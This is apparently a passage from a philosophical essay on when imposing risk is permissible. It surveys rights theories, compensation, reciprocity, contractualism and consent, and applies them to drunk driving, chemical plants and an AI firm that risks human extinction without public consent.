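McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, keeps the right against all risk but rejects the idea that infringing a right is always wrong. Suppose a man will die unless he takes medicine belonging to a neighbour who is on holiday and doesn't need it. Most people think the man may take it. McCarthy concludes that people may infringe a right when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

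The burden of a risk depends on both its probability and the size of the harm, so a tiny risk needs only a small benefit to justify it. The benefit of an ordinary drive justifies its risk. The benefit of speeding usually doesn't, but it may if the driver is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. McCarthy thinks that some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so severe that normally no benefit could justify them without that person's consent.

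McCarthy's account handles the chemical case better than a threshold does. Dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes one. He thinks the million small complaints combine into a stronger objection, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how. A worldwide risk would infringe eight billion rights.

Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. If wanting a slice of toast is enough to override a neighbour's right, the right hardly protects him. McCarthy replies to this kind of worry that trivial infringements are not a problem as long as the theory is correct about what people may do. He suspects that we don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough.

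McCarthy also has to explain why someone may go for a pleasant Sunday drive that gives a neighbour a one-in-a-million chance of death, but may not play Russian roulette on him with a million-chamber gun for the same amount of pleasure. He suggests that the difference may lie in the intention to endanger the neighbour. Smith responds with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he will play very low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees because he is hungry. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better than if he did.

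McCarthy's test is close to the expected-value test, but gives extra weight to the people exposed. He says that the benefits may have to be much greater than the burden, and that at least one person may have to gain more than any right-holder loses. The second condition would prevent millions of tiny conveniences from adding up to justify a serious risk. But a firm could meet it easily if the risk to each person were one in 10,000, since a single patient cured of cancer would gain far more than any one person loses by bearing that risk.

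### Who could be paid

Someone who takes a neighbour's medicine owes the neighbour compensation, and McCarthy argues that imposing a risk creates a similar obligation. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm has the same expected harm as a certain one-unit harm, so it would be odd if only the certain harm called for compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, also defend the idea that people are liable for the risks they impose.

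This gives the pedestrians a claim against the man with the parcel. But drivers don't pay everyone they pass, and working out how much they owed each person would take far longer than the drive. Paying only those who suffer harm would be simpler. Someone reliably promised full compensation is no worse off in expectation, at least for injuries that money can make up for.

The promise to compensate has to be reliable, but most people could not pay for a death or a serious injury. If people may take risks only when they can pay or have insurance, everyone else is again hardly able to act. Nozick thinks that a society that banned every uninsured risk would hardly be free, but he also asks why some people should bear the harm that comes from other people's freedom.

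He suggests that if a killer would owe money to the victim's estate, people could sell the right to that payment while they are alive. A company would buy thousands of these rights, giving each seller a little money to spend now. This wouldn't fully compensate the people who are killed, but people might find the arrangement reasonable in advance.

No such arrangement could work if everyone died, because there would be no estates to pay and no firms or courts left. Nobody would buy the right to collect a debt after human extinction. A smaller disaster would leave survivors, but the firm could go bankrupt long before it had paid them. If the disaster killed three million people, the firm would owe about $41 trillion at $13.7 million a life. A firm with $1 trillion could pay less than 3% of this, leaving most of the risk it imposed uncompensated.

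Payment in advance avoids this difficulty. For a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the firm would owe each person $1,370, or about $11 trillion for eight billion people. Even this might not be enough. Nozick distinguishes the sum that just makes up for a loss from the price someone would have negotiated beforehand. Many people would have demanded more than $1,370 if the firm had needed their consent, and some would have refused at any price.

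### Reciprocity

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people have a prima facie right not to be put at risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one person may expose another to the dangers of driving if the other may do the same to him. This reciprocity may explain why few pedestrians expect a payment from each car that passes them, since they put others at risk in the same way when they drive. In a complex society, people also exchange different kinds of risk, so Hansson's condition for imposing a risk is that it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

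Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, had applied a similar idea to the law of accidents. He contrasts two ways for courts to decide whether one person should pay for another's injury. They can compare the costs and benefits of the conduct, or they can consider how much risk each party imposed on the other and whether the one who caused the injury had an excuse. Fletcher thinks the second approach protects individuals better. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he described it as based on Kant's principles and the first as utilitarian.

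According to Nozick, the legal scholar Charles Fried suggests that people might accept such an exchange because they would prefer a system that lets them impose normal risks of death on each other to one that forbids it. Each person adds some danger to a common pool and gains the freedom to pursue his own goals. For example, two sober drivers who pass each other on the way to work endanger each other slightly, but both arrive sooner than if they had walked.

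The drunk driver imposes more risk on other people than they impose on him. Levitt and Porter estimate that he is 13 times as likely as a sober driver to cause a fatal crash, while the people he passes impose only the normal risk on him. He relies on their staying sober. This imbalance explains what is wrong with his trip even if the total danger is small. It also explains why the sober football fan can create the same total danger on his 65-mile drive without treating anyone unfairly.

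Hansson also requires the system to benefit the people exposed, because equal risks are not enough. If everyone in a town drove home drunk, the risks would be reciprocal, but the practice would still be bad for everyone who could have taken a cheap taxi.

Nozick points out that the exchange is unfair to some people even when the drivers are sober. A child killed by a car never gets the chance to drive. Every adult faced the same danger as a child, but that doesn't help her much. Hansson's wider exchange partly answers this objection, since children also benefit from food deliveries and school buses, but a child who dies at four has received very little of that benefit.

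Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that unequal risks matter less than Fletcher thinks, and finds no convincing moral reason to make people pay compensation simply because they imposed one. On this view, it matters more who could have avoided the danger and who benefits. This fits the case of the driver taking a dying woman to hospital, who seems much less to blame than the driver saving a taxi fare, although both impose the same unequal risk.

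### A firm outside the exchange

A firm that decides on its own to take a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone exposes other people to far more danger than they impose on it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may slightly endanger the firm's directors when he drives his tractor past them, but he can't put all of humanity at risk. Allowing him to take the same risk as the firm would not fix this imbalance, because if 7,000 people each independently took a one-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction, humanity would more likely than not die out. Unlike sober driving, which remains worthwhile when billions of people do it, this risk is tolerable, if at all, only when very few people take it.

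The firm's defenders can appeal to Hansson's wider exchange, in which people accept risks in return for benefits. People accept danger from power stations, chemical plants and lorries because they want electricity, medicine and food, even though few of them run a power station themselves. If a new technology brought everyone cheap medicine, the farmer might be treated fairly even though he imposed no similar risk in return. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise thinks that justice in accident law is largely about sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly.

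To use this defence, the firm has to show that the farmer does better under the whole arrangement than he would without the risk. If the medicine reaches only rich countries, or if a slower release would bring him the same medicine more safely, he has a reason to reject the arrangement. The firm would also need rules that share out the gains and limit how many others may take similar risks, and it can't create those rules alone.

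Rival firms may impose reciprocal risks, since each exposes the others' staff to the same danger. Two drunk drivers on the same road also impose reciprocal risks, but a pedestrian can still complain about both of them.

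## Whether the risk can be justified to each person exposed

The pedestrian who complains about two drunk drivers speaks only for himself, and his complaint doesn't depend on how many other people they endangered. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong, contractualism, around complaints of this kind. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on his or her own behalf, any principle that permitted it. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how much the alternative would burden other people. The pedestrian can reasonably reject a principle that lets people drive home drunk if it burdens him more than a ban would burden any one of the drinkers.

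### No adding up

Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we add up the viewers' annoyance, it outweighs Jones's pain as long as enough people are watching. Scanlon instead compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so his colleagues must free him, however large the audience.

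The usual defence of this method is that nobody experiences the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on two people in a room who each have a toothache. Neither person feels twice as much pain, even though you can say the room contains twice as much. For the same reason, a firm can't justify killing one person by pointing to a billion customers who each save a minute a day.

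Comparing people one at a time can also work against those exposed to a risk. The man with the parcel would lose $1 million by staying at home. If he spreads his one-in-200,000 chance of killing someone evenly over 1,000 pedestrians, each bears a risk worth about 7 cents, valuing a life at $13.7 million. Measured in money, his complaint about a ban is far stronger than any of theirs. A contractualist could reply that complaints should reflect how people's lives go, and that another million does little for a man who is already rich. But a million might transform a poor man's life, and then it is harder to see how any single pedestrian could object.

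### Chances beforehand, harm afterwards

Jones was certain to suffer, whereas a dangerous technology gives each person only a chance of harm. Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint that chance gives someone. On the ex ante view, the complaint's strength depends on the person's chance of harm beforehand, so a 1% risk of death gives someone about a hundredth of the complaint that certain death would. On the ex post view, its strength depends on the harm the eventual victim suffers.

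Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so we should expect about 1,000 children to die with this vaccine. On the ex post view, dying gives a child a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg does, so we have to give all the children the first vaccine.

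Frick asks what we would do if there were only one child. Rüger supposes that, for this child, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine then gives her 8 and the risky one gives her 9.99 on average, so someone who cared only about her would choose the risky one. Adding more children in the same position creates no conflict of interest, so the choice should be the same for a million. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew.

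Bostrom's surgery argument has a similar form, but it works only if the gamble is good for everyone. In the earlier example of a 50% risk of death taken for 20 extra years of life, a man with five years left gains 7.5 years on average, while a woman with 60 years left loses 20. Her complaint against the launch is stronger than his complaint against a ban, so on the ex ante view the launch is wrong, even if a thousand people stand to gain for each one who stands to lose.

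Sophia Reibetanz proposed a mixed view in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998). On her view, if we know that an act will harm somebody, the victim's complaint has its full weight even though we can't name the victim. If the act might harm nobody, we discount the complaint by the improbability of harm. Scanlon also relied on ex post complaints in his 1998 book, but he later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

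The ex ante view has more trouble with rescues. In another of Frick's cases, we can either save a trapped miner or spend the money making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The safety work would save two lives on average, but no future worker has a complaint nearly as strong as the trapped miner's, so on the ex ante view we should rescue him. Many people would agree. With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but on the ex ante view we should still rescue the miner. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that contractualists sometimes need other principles that take account of the total loss of life. Rüger objects that we learn little from a theory if its supporters can set it aside whenever they dislike what it implies.

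### Victims nobody can name

On the ex ante view, what we should do also depends heavily on whether we know who will be harmed. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of reinforced glass. He will shoot either at the weak box, killing the woman inside, or at the other 25, leaving each hostage there slightly but permanently disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and would do better on average if the villain shot at it. On the ex ante view, we should then let the woman inside die, although the only difference is that we can't see who she is.

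A firm could exploit this by making sure it never learned whom its product would kill. Frick partly rules this out, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than people could reasonably demand. A firm that skipped a cheap genetic test would have no excuse, but one that faced an extremely expensive test might.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, instead distinguishes doomed victims from luckless ones. If a gene already determines who will die, the person with the gene is doomed. She is a real individual whose death is certain, so she has a full complaint whether or not anyone knows who she is. If a genuinely random process will select the victim later, that victim is luckless. Nobody yet faces certain death, so everyone's complaint is small. Steuwer illustrates the difference with a story about wartime pilots who had a one in four chance of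 surviving their missions. Their commanders could have raised their average chance to one in two by sending half of them on one-way flights with extra bombs and sparing the rest, but rejected the plan. Most people sympathise with the commanders, even though the plan would have saved lives.

Joe Horton argues in "Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk" (2017) that a rule of minimising the strongest complaint has implausible results under risk, whether complaints are assessed ex ante or ex post. Some philosophers respond by allowing limited aggregation, so that many cases of paralysis can together outweigh one death but no number of headaches can. Horton argues that this view also fails once people make a series of risky decisions. Suppose a pill cures migraine but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing whoever takes it. Giving it to any one sufferer seems right. But if doctors give it to eight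 billion sufferers in turn, about eight will die, and supporters of limited aggregation would never let eight people die to cure migraines.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without any risk. Wu blames certain principles about how choices made at different times must fit together, and thinks we have independent reasons to doubt them. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends limited aggregation against a dilemma posed by Horton. Someone could also say that the eight people who die from the pill each took a gamble that was in their own interest, and that nobody sacrificed them for other people's comfort. A firm can say this only if the people it endangers are the ones who benefit.

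### Fried's dilemma

The legal scholar Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, sees a more basic problem. If people judge a principle by their own prospects under it, each will generally prefer the one that does best for her on average. When risks and benefits fall evenly, this is roughly the principle with the largest total benefit, so contractualists in effect end up with cost-benefit analysis. If people instead know in advance how they will fare, somebody will veto almost every principle, since few of us would agree to die so that our fellow citizens could have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this result, which is another form of the paralysis problem.

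Reibetanz's mixed view is meant to avoid both outcomes by giving full weight only to certain harms. Fried replies that whether a harm counts as certain depends on how we describe the act. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to ten million people, we can describe the campaign as exposing each patient to a tiny risk or as expected to kill about ten people. And strictly speaking, no harm is certain, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. Steuwer makes a similar point about a coin toss that will harm one of two people. If there is a minute chance that the coin will land on its edge and harm neither, the harm is no longer certain, but nothing important has changed.

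Scanlon's own solution is to require adequate precautions. He thinks a company that takes them may build television towers, even knowing that the project will probably injure some workers. Fried questions whether applying such rules differs much from weighing costs against benefits. To decide whether another safety harness is necessary, we seem to need to know what it costs and how many falls it would prevent. Suikkanen suggests combining the two perspectives by counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

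The objection that the ex ante view reduces to cost-benefit analysis is weakest when the risks and benefits go to different people. Fried accepts this, but considers such cases exceptional when the risk is of bodily harm. The farmer who has never used a chatbot is one such case, because a release exposes him to the same danger as the firm's customers and gives him almost none of the benefit. If the danger to him is greater than what any one customer would lose by doing without the product, he can reject the release, even if the total benefit is enormous.

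Fried also leaves out most conduct that societies treat as criminal, reasoning that it has no benefits worth counting, so banning it requires no difficult trade-offs. Drunk driving presumably falls into this category, but a useful though dangerous technology does not, so a contractualist can't condemn the firm responsible for it as easily as they can condemn a drunk driver.

### Three ways to expect 80 million deaths

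Suppose that eight billion people each have a 1% chance of dying because of a new technology. This could happen in three ways.

- **Separate risks.** Each person faces an independent 1% chance of death, as if everyone drew a ticket from their own box of a hundred.
- **One shared risk.** A single event has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise nobody dies.
- **A certain toll.** Exactly 80 million people will die, but nobody knows which.

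The expected number of deaths is 80 million whether people face separate risks or one shared risk. With separate risks, the actual number will almost certainly be within 50,000 of that. The chance that nobody dies, written as a decimal, has about 35 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. With one shared risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

| View | Separate risks | One shared risk | A certain toll |
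|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting only people now alive | 80 million expected deaths | 80 million expected deaths | 80 million expected deaths |
| Ex ante (Frick) | 8 billion complaints at 1% strength | 8 billion at 1% | 8 billion at 1% |
| Ex ante with objective chances (Steuwer) | 8 billion at 1% | 8 billion at 1% | 80 million at full strength if the victims are already fixed; otherwise 8 billion at 1% |
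| Mixed (Reibetanz) | Full strength, if near-certainty counts as certainty | 1% | Full strength |
| Ex post, discounted by improbability | About 80 million at almost full strength | 8 billion at 1% | 80 million at full strength |

The bottom row applies Steuwer's suggestion for supporters of the ex post view. Since we can't know in advance who the victims will be, they would rank people from worst off to best off in every possible outcome, and then ask how likely the person in each position is to be harmed. The worst-off person may be someone different in each outcome. With separate risks, whoever is worst off is virtually certain to die, and so is whoever is 79-millionth worst off. With one shared risk, the worst-off person has a 99% chance of surviving, so their complaint is only a hundredth as strong.

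Supporters of the ex post view therefore object least to the only version that could kill everyone. If a benefit could justify a 1% chance of death but not certain death, they would forbid the separate risks and the certain toll but permit the risk to all of humanity. Many people would instead object most to the risk to all of humanity.

They could avoid this by adding up the eight billion small complaints. Steuwer doubts that they can do so without also adding up the football fans' complaints, which would mean leaving Jones in the transmitter room. The cases may differ because each small complaint is about death, while the fans are merely annoyed. But if a tiny chance of death is different in kind from annoyance, someone with an ex ante view can add up such chances too, and the ex post view loses one of its main attractions.

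Splitting up a decision can also change the ex post answer. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a finger, and a chemical that neutralises it but gives each of 40 million people an independent one-in-40-million chance of death. The chance that at least one Californian dies is about 63%, which may be too high to justify saving everyone's fingers. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%. On the ex post view, it may therefore be wrong for the state government to use the chemical but permissible for each small county to use it, although every resident faces the same risk either way.

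Steuwer's own view avoids these problems, but it is hard to apply to a technology that engineers don't understand. If the engineers' 1% risk estimate reflects their ignorance rather than a random process, then either everyone is already doomed or everyone is already safe. We can infer from the description "the person with the gene" that there will be a victim, but we can't infer from any description of this technology's victims whether there will be any.

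### Weak claims against catastrophe

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, asks what these views imply about preventing a disaster. In Curran's example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people. The research would cut the chance of an accident that kills everyone in the country from one in a million to one in two million. That would save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment.

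Ex ante, each citizen's claim to the research is tiny compared with a patient's claim to treatment. If the risks were independent, the ex post view would favour the research, because Arthur could expect about 50 more people to die without it. But the citizens' fates are linked, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Each of the 100 million potential deaths must be discounted by 99.99995%, leaving 100 million very weak claims against the patients' ten strong ones. The ex post view therefore also requires Arthur to treat the patients.

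Limited aggregation might allow the citizens to combine their claims, but Curran thinks a claim that small should not count against a patient's life. She imagines a man who sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong for him to refuse to help because of that risk. She argues that it would likewise be wrong for the citizens to put their own very small risks ahead of the ten patients' lives.

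Curran's argument is less convincing for larger risks. If Harry had a 1% chance of dying on the road, many people would call him a hero for crossing and not blame him for refusing. By her test, a 1% risk might then be serious enough to count against a death, and the eight billion people in the shared-risk example could combine their complaints.

Arthur's choice also differs from a firm's, because he is deciding whom to protect and the firm is deciding whether to create a danger. The citizens' claims are weak only compared with those of people who are otherwise certain to die. If a firm could avoid imposing a risk by making customers wait six months for a better product, even a heavily discounted complaint about death may be the strongest one.

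Curran finds it hard to give up either the belief that we may not let one person die to spare many people an inconvenience or the belief that we may spend money on preventing disasters. She suggests that there may be no theory that consistently includes both. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reaches a related conclusion about public health. He thinks the ex ante view fits many of our judgements about prevention but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

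### Who can object to extinction

A shared risk could also cause human extinction. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from existing, destroy the only known form of intelligent life, bring pain or early death to people now alive, and cause them distress. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only these give some particular person a complaint. People who never exist can't reject a principle, and the loss of intelligent life and its civilisation is not by itself a burden on anybody.

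A contractualist therefore has no objection to extinction as such. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out but no one would be wronged. If a technology killed eight billion people, each would have the same complaint as anyone killed in an accident. Those complaints would be just as strong if another billion people lived safely on another planet, although on Parfit's view those people's survival would matter enormously because human history could continue.

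Existing people may still care about what happens after they die. A woman who has spent her life restoring a forest for her grandchildren could object that extinction would make her work pointless. Contractualists can count her distress if she sees the disaster coming. If it kills everyone instantly and without warning, they can count her objection only by holding that the failure of her plans burdens her even though she never learns of it.

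### Compared with drunk driving

The ex ante test makes it hard for contractualists to condemn a single drunk trip. By the earlier estimate, a drunk driver who passes 1,000 people gives each a one-in-two-billion chance of death. Avoiding that risk is worth less than a cent to each of them, a much smaller burden than the driver's $40 taxi fare. But Scanlon asks whether people could reject a principle, and a principle that allowed this trip would allow everyone to drive home drunk.

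Even though drunk driving is illegal, drunk drivers' crashes killed 3,174 people outside the drunk drivers' own cars in the United States in 2024, or about one resident in 107,000. The number would presumably be higher if drunk driving were legal. Drinkers would lose little from a ban, because they can usually arrange another way home and they are the people drunk driving kills most often. Everyone else therefore has good reason to reject a rule permitting it. The case is even stronger on the ex post view, since some people are practically certain to die, and the loss of each one's life is weighed against the price of a taxi. Sober drivers also kill thousands of people a year, so supporters of the ex post view need Scanlon's requirement of adequate precautions to explain why driving is ever allowed. Drunk drivers fail to take one of the easiest precautions, which is staying sober.

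Contractualists should condemn a firm that takes a 1% chance of killing everyone far more strongly than they condemn the drunk driver. Each person's risk is 20 million times a passer-by's risk from one drunk trip, and about 1,000 times an American's yearly risk from drunk drivers. At $13.7 million a life, a 1% risk of death is valued at $137,000, so the farmer can reject the release because of his own risk alone. His complaint would be just as strong if he were the only person exposed, so it does not depend on the number of people at risk, which is what makes the gamble catastrophic.

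For the same reason, the objection weakens quickly as the probability falls. If the chance of killing everyone is one in a million, each person's risk is about a ninth of an American's yearly risk from drunk drivers, though the expected death toll is 8,000. At a chance of one in 107,000, the two individual risks are equal. The release would then have an expected toll of about 75,000, compared with 3,174 actual deaths from a year of drunk driving, but no single person would have a stronger complaint about the release than about the drunk driving. Contractualists who find this unacceptable can follow Frick and add a separate principle about the total loss of life. Their objection to the firm would then rest mainly on the expected death toll, as a utilitarian's would.

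## Consent by individuals and by the public

Contractualists ask what people could reasonably reject, which they can work out without consulting anyone. But actual consent can make a large moral difference. Suppose a drunk driver offers a colleague a lift home. She is sober and has watched him finish a bottle of wine, but she accepts because she doesn't want to wait for the bus. On the way, they narrowly miss a pedestrian. The colleague was in at least as much danger as the pedestrian, but she has much less to complain about because she knew the risk and chose to take it.

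In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, MacLean (2012) notes that informed consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from felonious assault, and employment from servitude. A person who consents releases someone else from a duty to her. The colleague can release the driver from his duty not to endanger her, but she can't release him from his duty to the pedestrian.

Her consent also has to be valid. Her complaint is nearly as strong as the pedestrian's if the driver told her he had drunk only water, if she was too drunk to think about the risk, or if he threatened to leave her on a motorway at night.

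### Four kinds of consent

The colleague gives explicit consent if she says "yes, drive me". The pedestrian gave no such consent, and the driver could hardly have asked everyone on the route. The owner of a dangerous chemical plant could ask its neighbours, though. If all of them understood the danger and accepted it in return for cheap electricity, they would be in much the same position as the colleague.

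Tacit consent is consent inferred from what someone does. A man who buys a house next to a plant, at a 30% discount because of the danger, has arguably accepted the risk. But his neighbour may have lived there before the plant was built, or may be unable to afford to move. David Hume made a similar point about governments in the eighteenth century. If a man was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left, we can't infer from his staying aboard that he accepts the captain's authority. Similarly, a pedestrian knows that some drivers are drunk, but going for a walk doesn't show that he consents to that risk, just as it doesn't show that he consents to being mugged.

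Some analysts infer consent from people's other choices. On this view, if the plant's neighbour rides a motorcycle every weekend, he tacitly consents to the smaller risk the plant imposes. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, objects that this assumes we can measure different risks on one objective scale, and that people's values stay the same across different parts of life. The neighbour may love motorcycling and can stop whenever he likes. Wong also worries that experts who infer consent this way end up making other people's decisions for them.

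Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under certain conditions. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. The pedestrian might well have accepted the risk from a driver rushing a dying woman to hospital, but not from one trying to save a taxi fare. The plant's owner has less excuse for guessing what the neighbours would accept, because they can be asked. Wong raises a more general doubt, which also applies to contractualism. If a hypothetical agreement has moral force only because its terms are fair, we could appeal to their fairness directly and leave consent out.

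Collective consent, meaning authorisation by a public through a legitimate procedure, fits the pedestrian's case well. Legislatures have allowed sober driving and forbidden drunk driving, so only the sober driver can point to a public decision in his favour. For people living near the plant, a regulator usually decides what risk is allowed. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986), MacLean points out that legislatures did not set up such agencies to do whatever they please, and asks how regulators can appeal to the consent of the governed when opinions are divided. A resident who voted against the government may feel that he hasn't consented at all.

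### What consent can legitimate

In *Risk and Consent* (1982), MacLean argues that centralised decisions to impose risks need a justification, and that the most promising one is the consent of the people affected. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will help much in deciding how safe is safe enough. Since nobody can get actual consent from large numbers of people, he turns to less direct kinds. He describes three models of consent, and those with more power to justify a decision are more controversial.

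Demanding consent for every risk would bring back the paralysis problem, for which Steigleder cites Samuel Scheffler's essay "The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity" (1985). So a critic who objects that a firm never asked the public has to explain why people are entitled to refuse this risk but not the risk from a neighbour's toaster. They are surely entitled to refuse a 1% chance of everyone being killed, but perhaps not a one-in-a-billion chance.

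### A veto for everyone

A patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this right with Plato's view that the sick should go to a physician and that people who want to be governed should go to someone able to govern. The patient's veto is tolerable partly because other people usually lose little by it.

Even if each of a plant's 10,000 neighbours is 99.9% likely to agree to the risk, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000. Someone might also refuse just to get a large payment. And a veto can leave people in danger, for example by blocking a new plant that would have replaced a dirtier one.

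Sven Ove Hansson concludes that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions about groups. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. Any weaker rule, in words Häggström quotes, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks we should not call that informed consent. He adds that it is often impossible to say exactly who is affected.

Hansson's main objection is that under informed consent, people can only accept or reject a finished proposal. The plant's neighbours may want it ten miles further away, or may prefer a wind farm, but they have no part in working out these alternatives if the owner only asks them for a yes or a no. Hansson accepts that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

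The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks Hansson's objection about vetoes goes too far. He argues that individual vetoes are sometimes useful in collective decisions, and that where they aren't, each person's say should depend on how much they have at stake. For instance, a landowner to whom a field means nothing should not be able to veto its use if other people need it to survive.

The outcome depends on how we measure these stakes. Suppose the plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours a one-in-10,000 chance of death and saves each of a million customers $50. If stakes are expected losses and a life is worth $13.7 million, the neighbours have $1.4 million at stake and the customers have $50 million, so the customers win, as they would in a cost-benefit analysis. If we instead count everything the neighbours could lose, they have $13.7 billion at stake and outweigh the customers by 274 to one. But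 this measure ignores how unlikely the loss is, so people who fear toaster fires could outvote everyone who wants to use a toaster.

### Consenting to a change in the climate

Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest analogy to deploying AI that is more capable than humans. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of its effects. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, scientists should consult the people their work affects and ideally get their prior informed consent.

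Wong doubts that anyone could get explicit consent from the whole world. Even if someone could, scientists don't understand the effects well enough to inform people properly, and consent is hardly voluntary when refusing makes no difference. The lack of information may be less serious than it looks, because people can knowingly accept unknown odds, as volunteers in early drug trials do, provided the researchers admit the odds are unknown.

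Wong concludes that the kind of consent we demand depends on the kind of democracy we believe in. People who think citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while those who favour representative government may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide. Wong describes a proposal of the second kind by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, which requires the institutions to represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing institution represents everyone in the way a parliament represents a country. The condition about rights also means that a vote can't settle everything, because the risk might still violate the rights of those who voted against it.

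### Asking the world about superintelligence

The driver in Häggström's taxi example at least asks his passengers before jumping the bridge. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström wants the public to consent collectively and democratically, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He doesn't propose giving everyone a veto, which he agrees would amount to a ban. He thinks the public is owed a say even without a catastrophe, because advanced AI is likely to disrupt every part of the labour market.

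In the later essay where he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, Häggström calls Bostrom's silence about consent a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". A defender could answer that Bostrom was calculating whether a launch would be good for people, not who may decide. A doctor can work out that surgery is in a patient's interest before discussing it with him. But she may not operate without his consent, however good her calculation, so Bostrom's calculation alone could not justify a launch.

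Presidential elections are weak evidence that the public consents to AI risk, because each vote covers hundreds of issues. A firm's defenders might point out that Americans elected a president who opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% of American adults disapprove of his handling of AI. In August 2025, Häggström saw no sign of the elections he wanted. Data centres had become prominent in major American races by October 2026, but votes about data centres don't show whether the public accepts a risk of human extinction.

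American elections also leave out most of the people at risk. In Chandler, Arizona, a town vote on self-driving cars would have included nearly everyone the cars endangered. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote could not authorise a risk to everyone else. A catastrophic risk affects everyone, and it is hard to ask them all for consent. Many people live under governments that don't hold free elections, and a dictator's signature on a treaty does not show that his subjects agree.

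In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that giving a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's fate is highly risky. They want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking, using surveys and public deliberation. Their main target is the small, wealthy and unrepresentative field that studies existential risk, which includes many critics of AI firms. Their argument therefore applies to those critics as well as to the firms. It implies that a few worried philosophers may not decide alone that everyone should give up the benefits of AI, just as an executive may not gamble on everyone's behalf.

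### People who vote no

If the whole world voted and 60% of people accepted the risk, about 3.2 billion people would be exposed despite having refused. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2016), an online forum on political thought, makes an objection that applies here. People can buy sausages only from makers whose procedures they think are reliable enough to risk a stomach ache, but they can't choose their legislature in the same way. On this view, someone who willingly submits to a risky procedure may have to accept the results, but it doesn't follow that others may impose the procedure on people who never agreed to it.

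Some majority decisions that create risks must be permissible, because otherwise no town could build a road. It seems to matter whether the majority shares the danger. If 900 townspeople vote to put a chemical plant beside the homes of the other 100, they impose the danger on their neighbours and avoid it themselves. If the plant endangers all 1,000 equally, the people who vote for it at least risk their own lives too. Everyone shares a risk of human extinction, but the benefits of taking that risk may go to only some people. A majority who expected to become rich or live much longer could still be risking the lives of people who expected neither.

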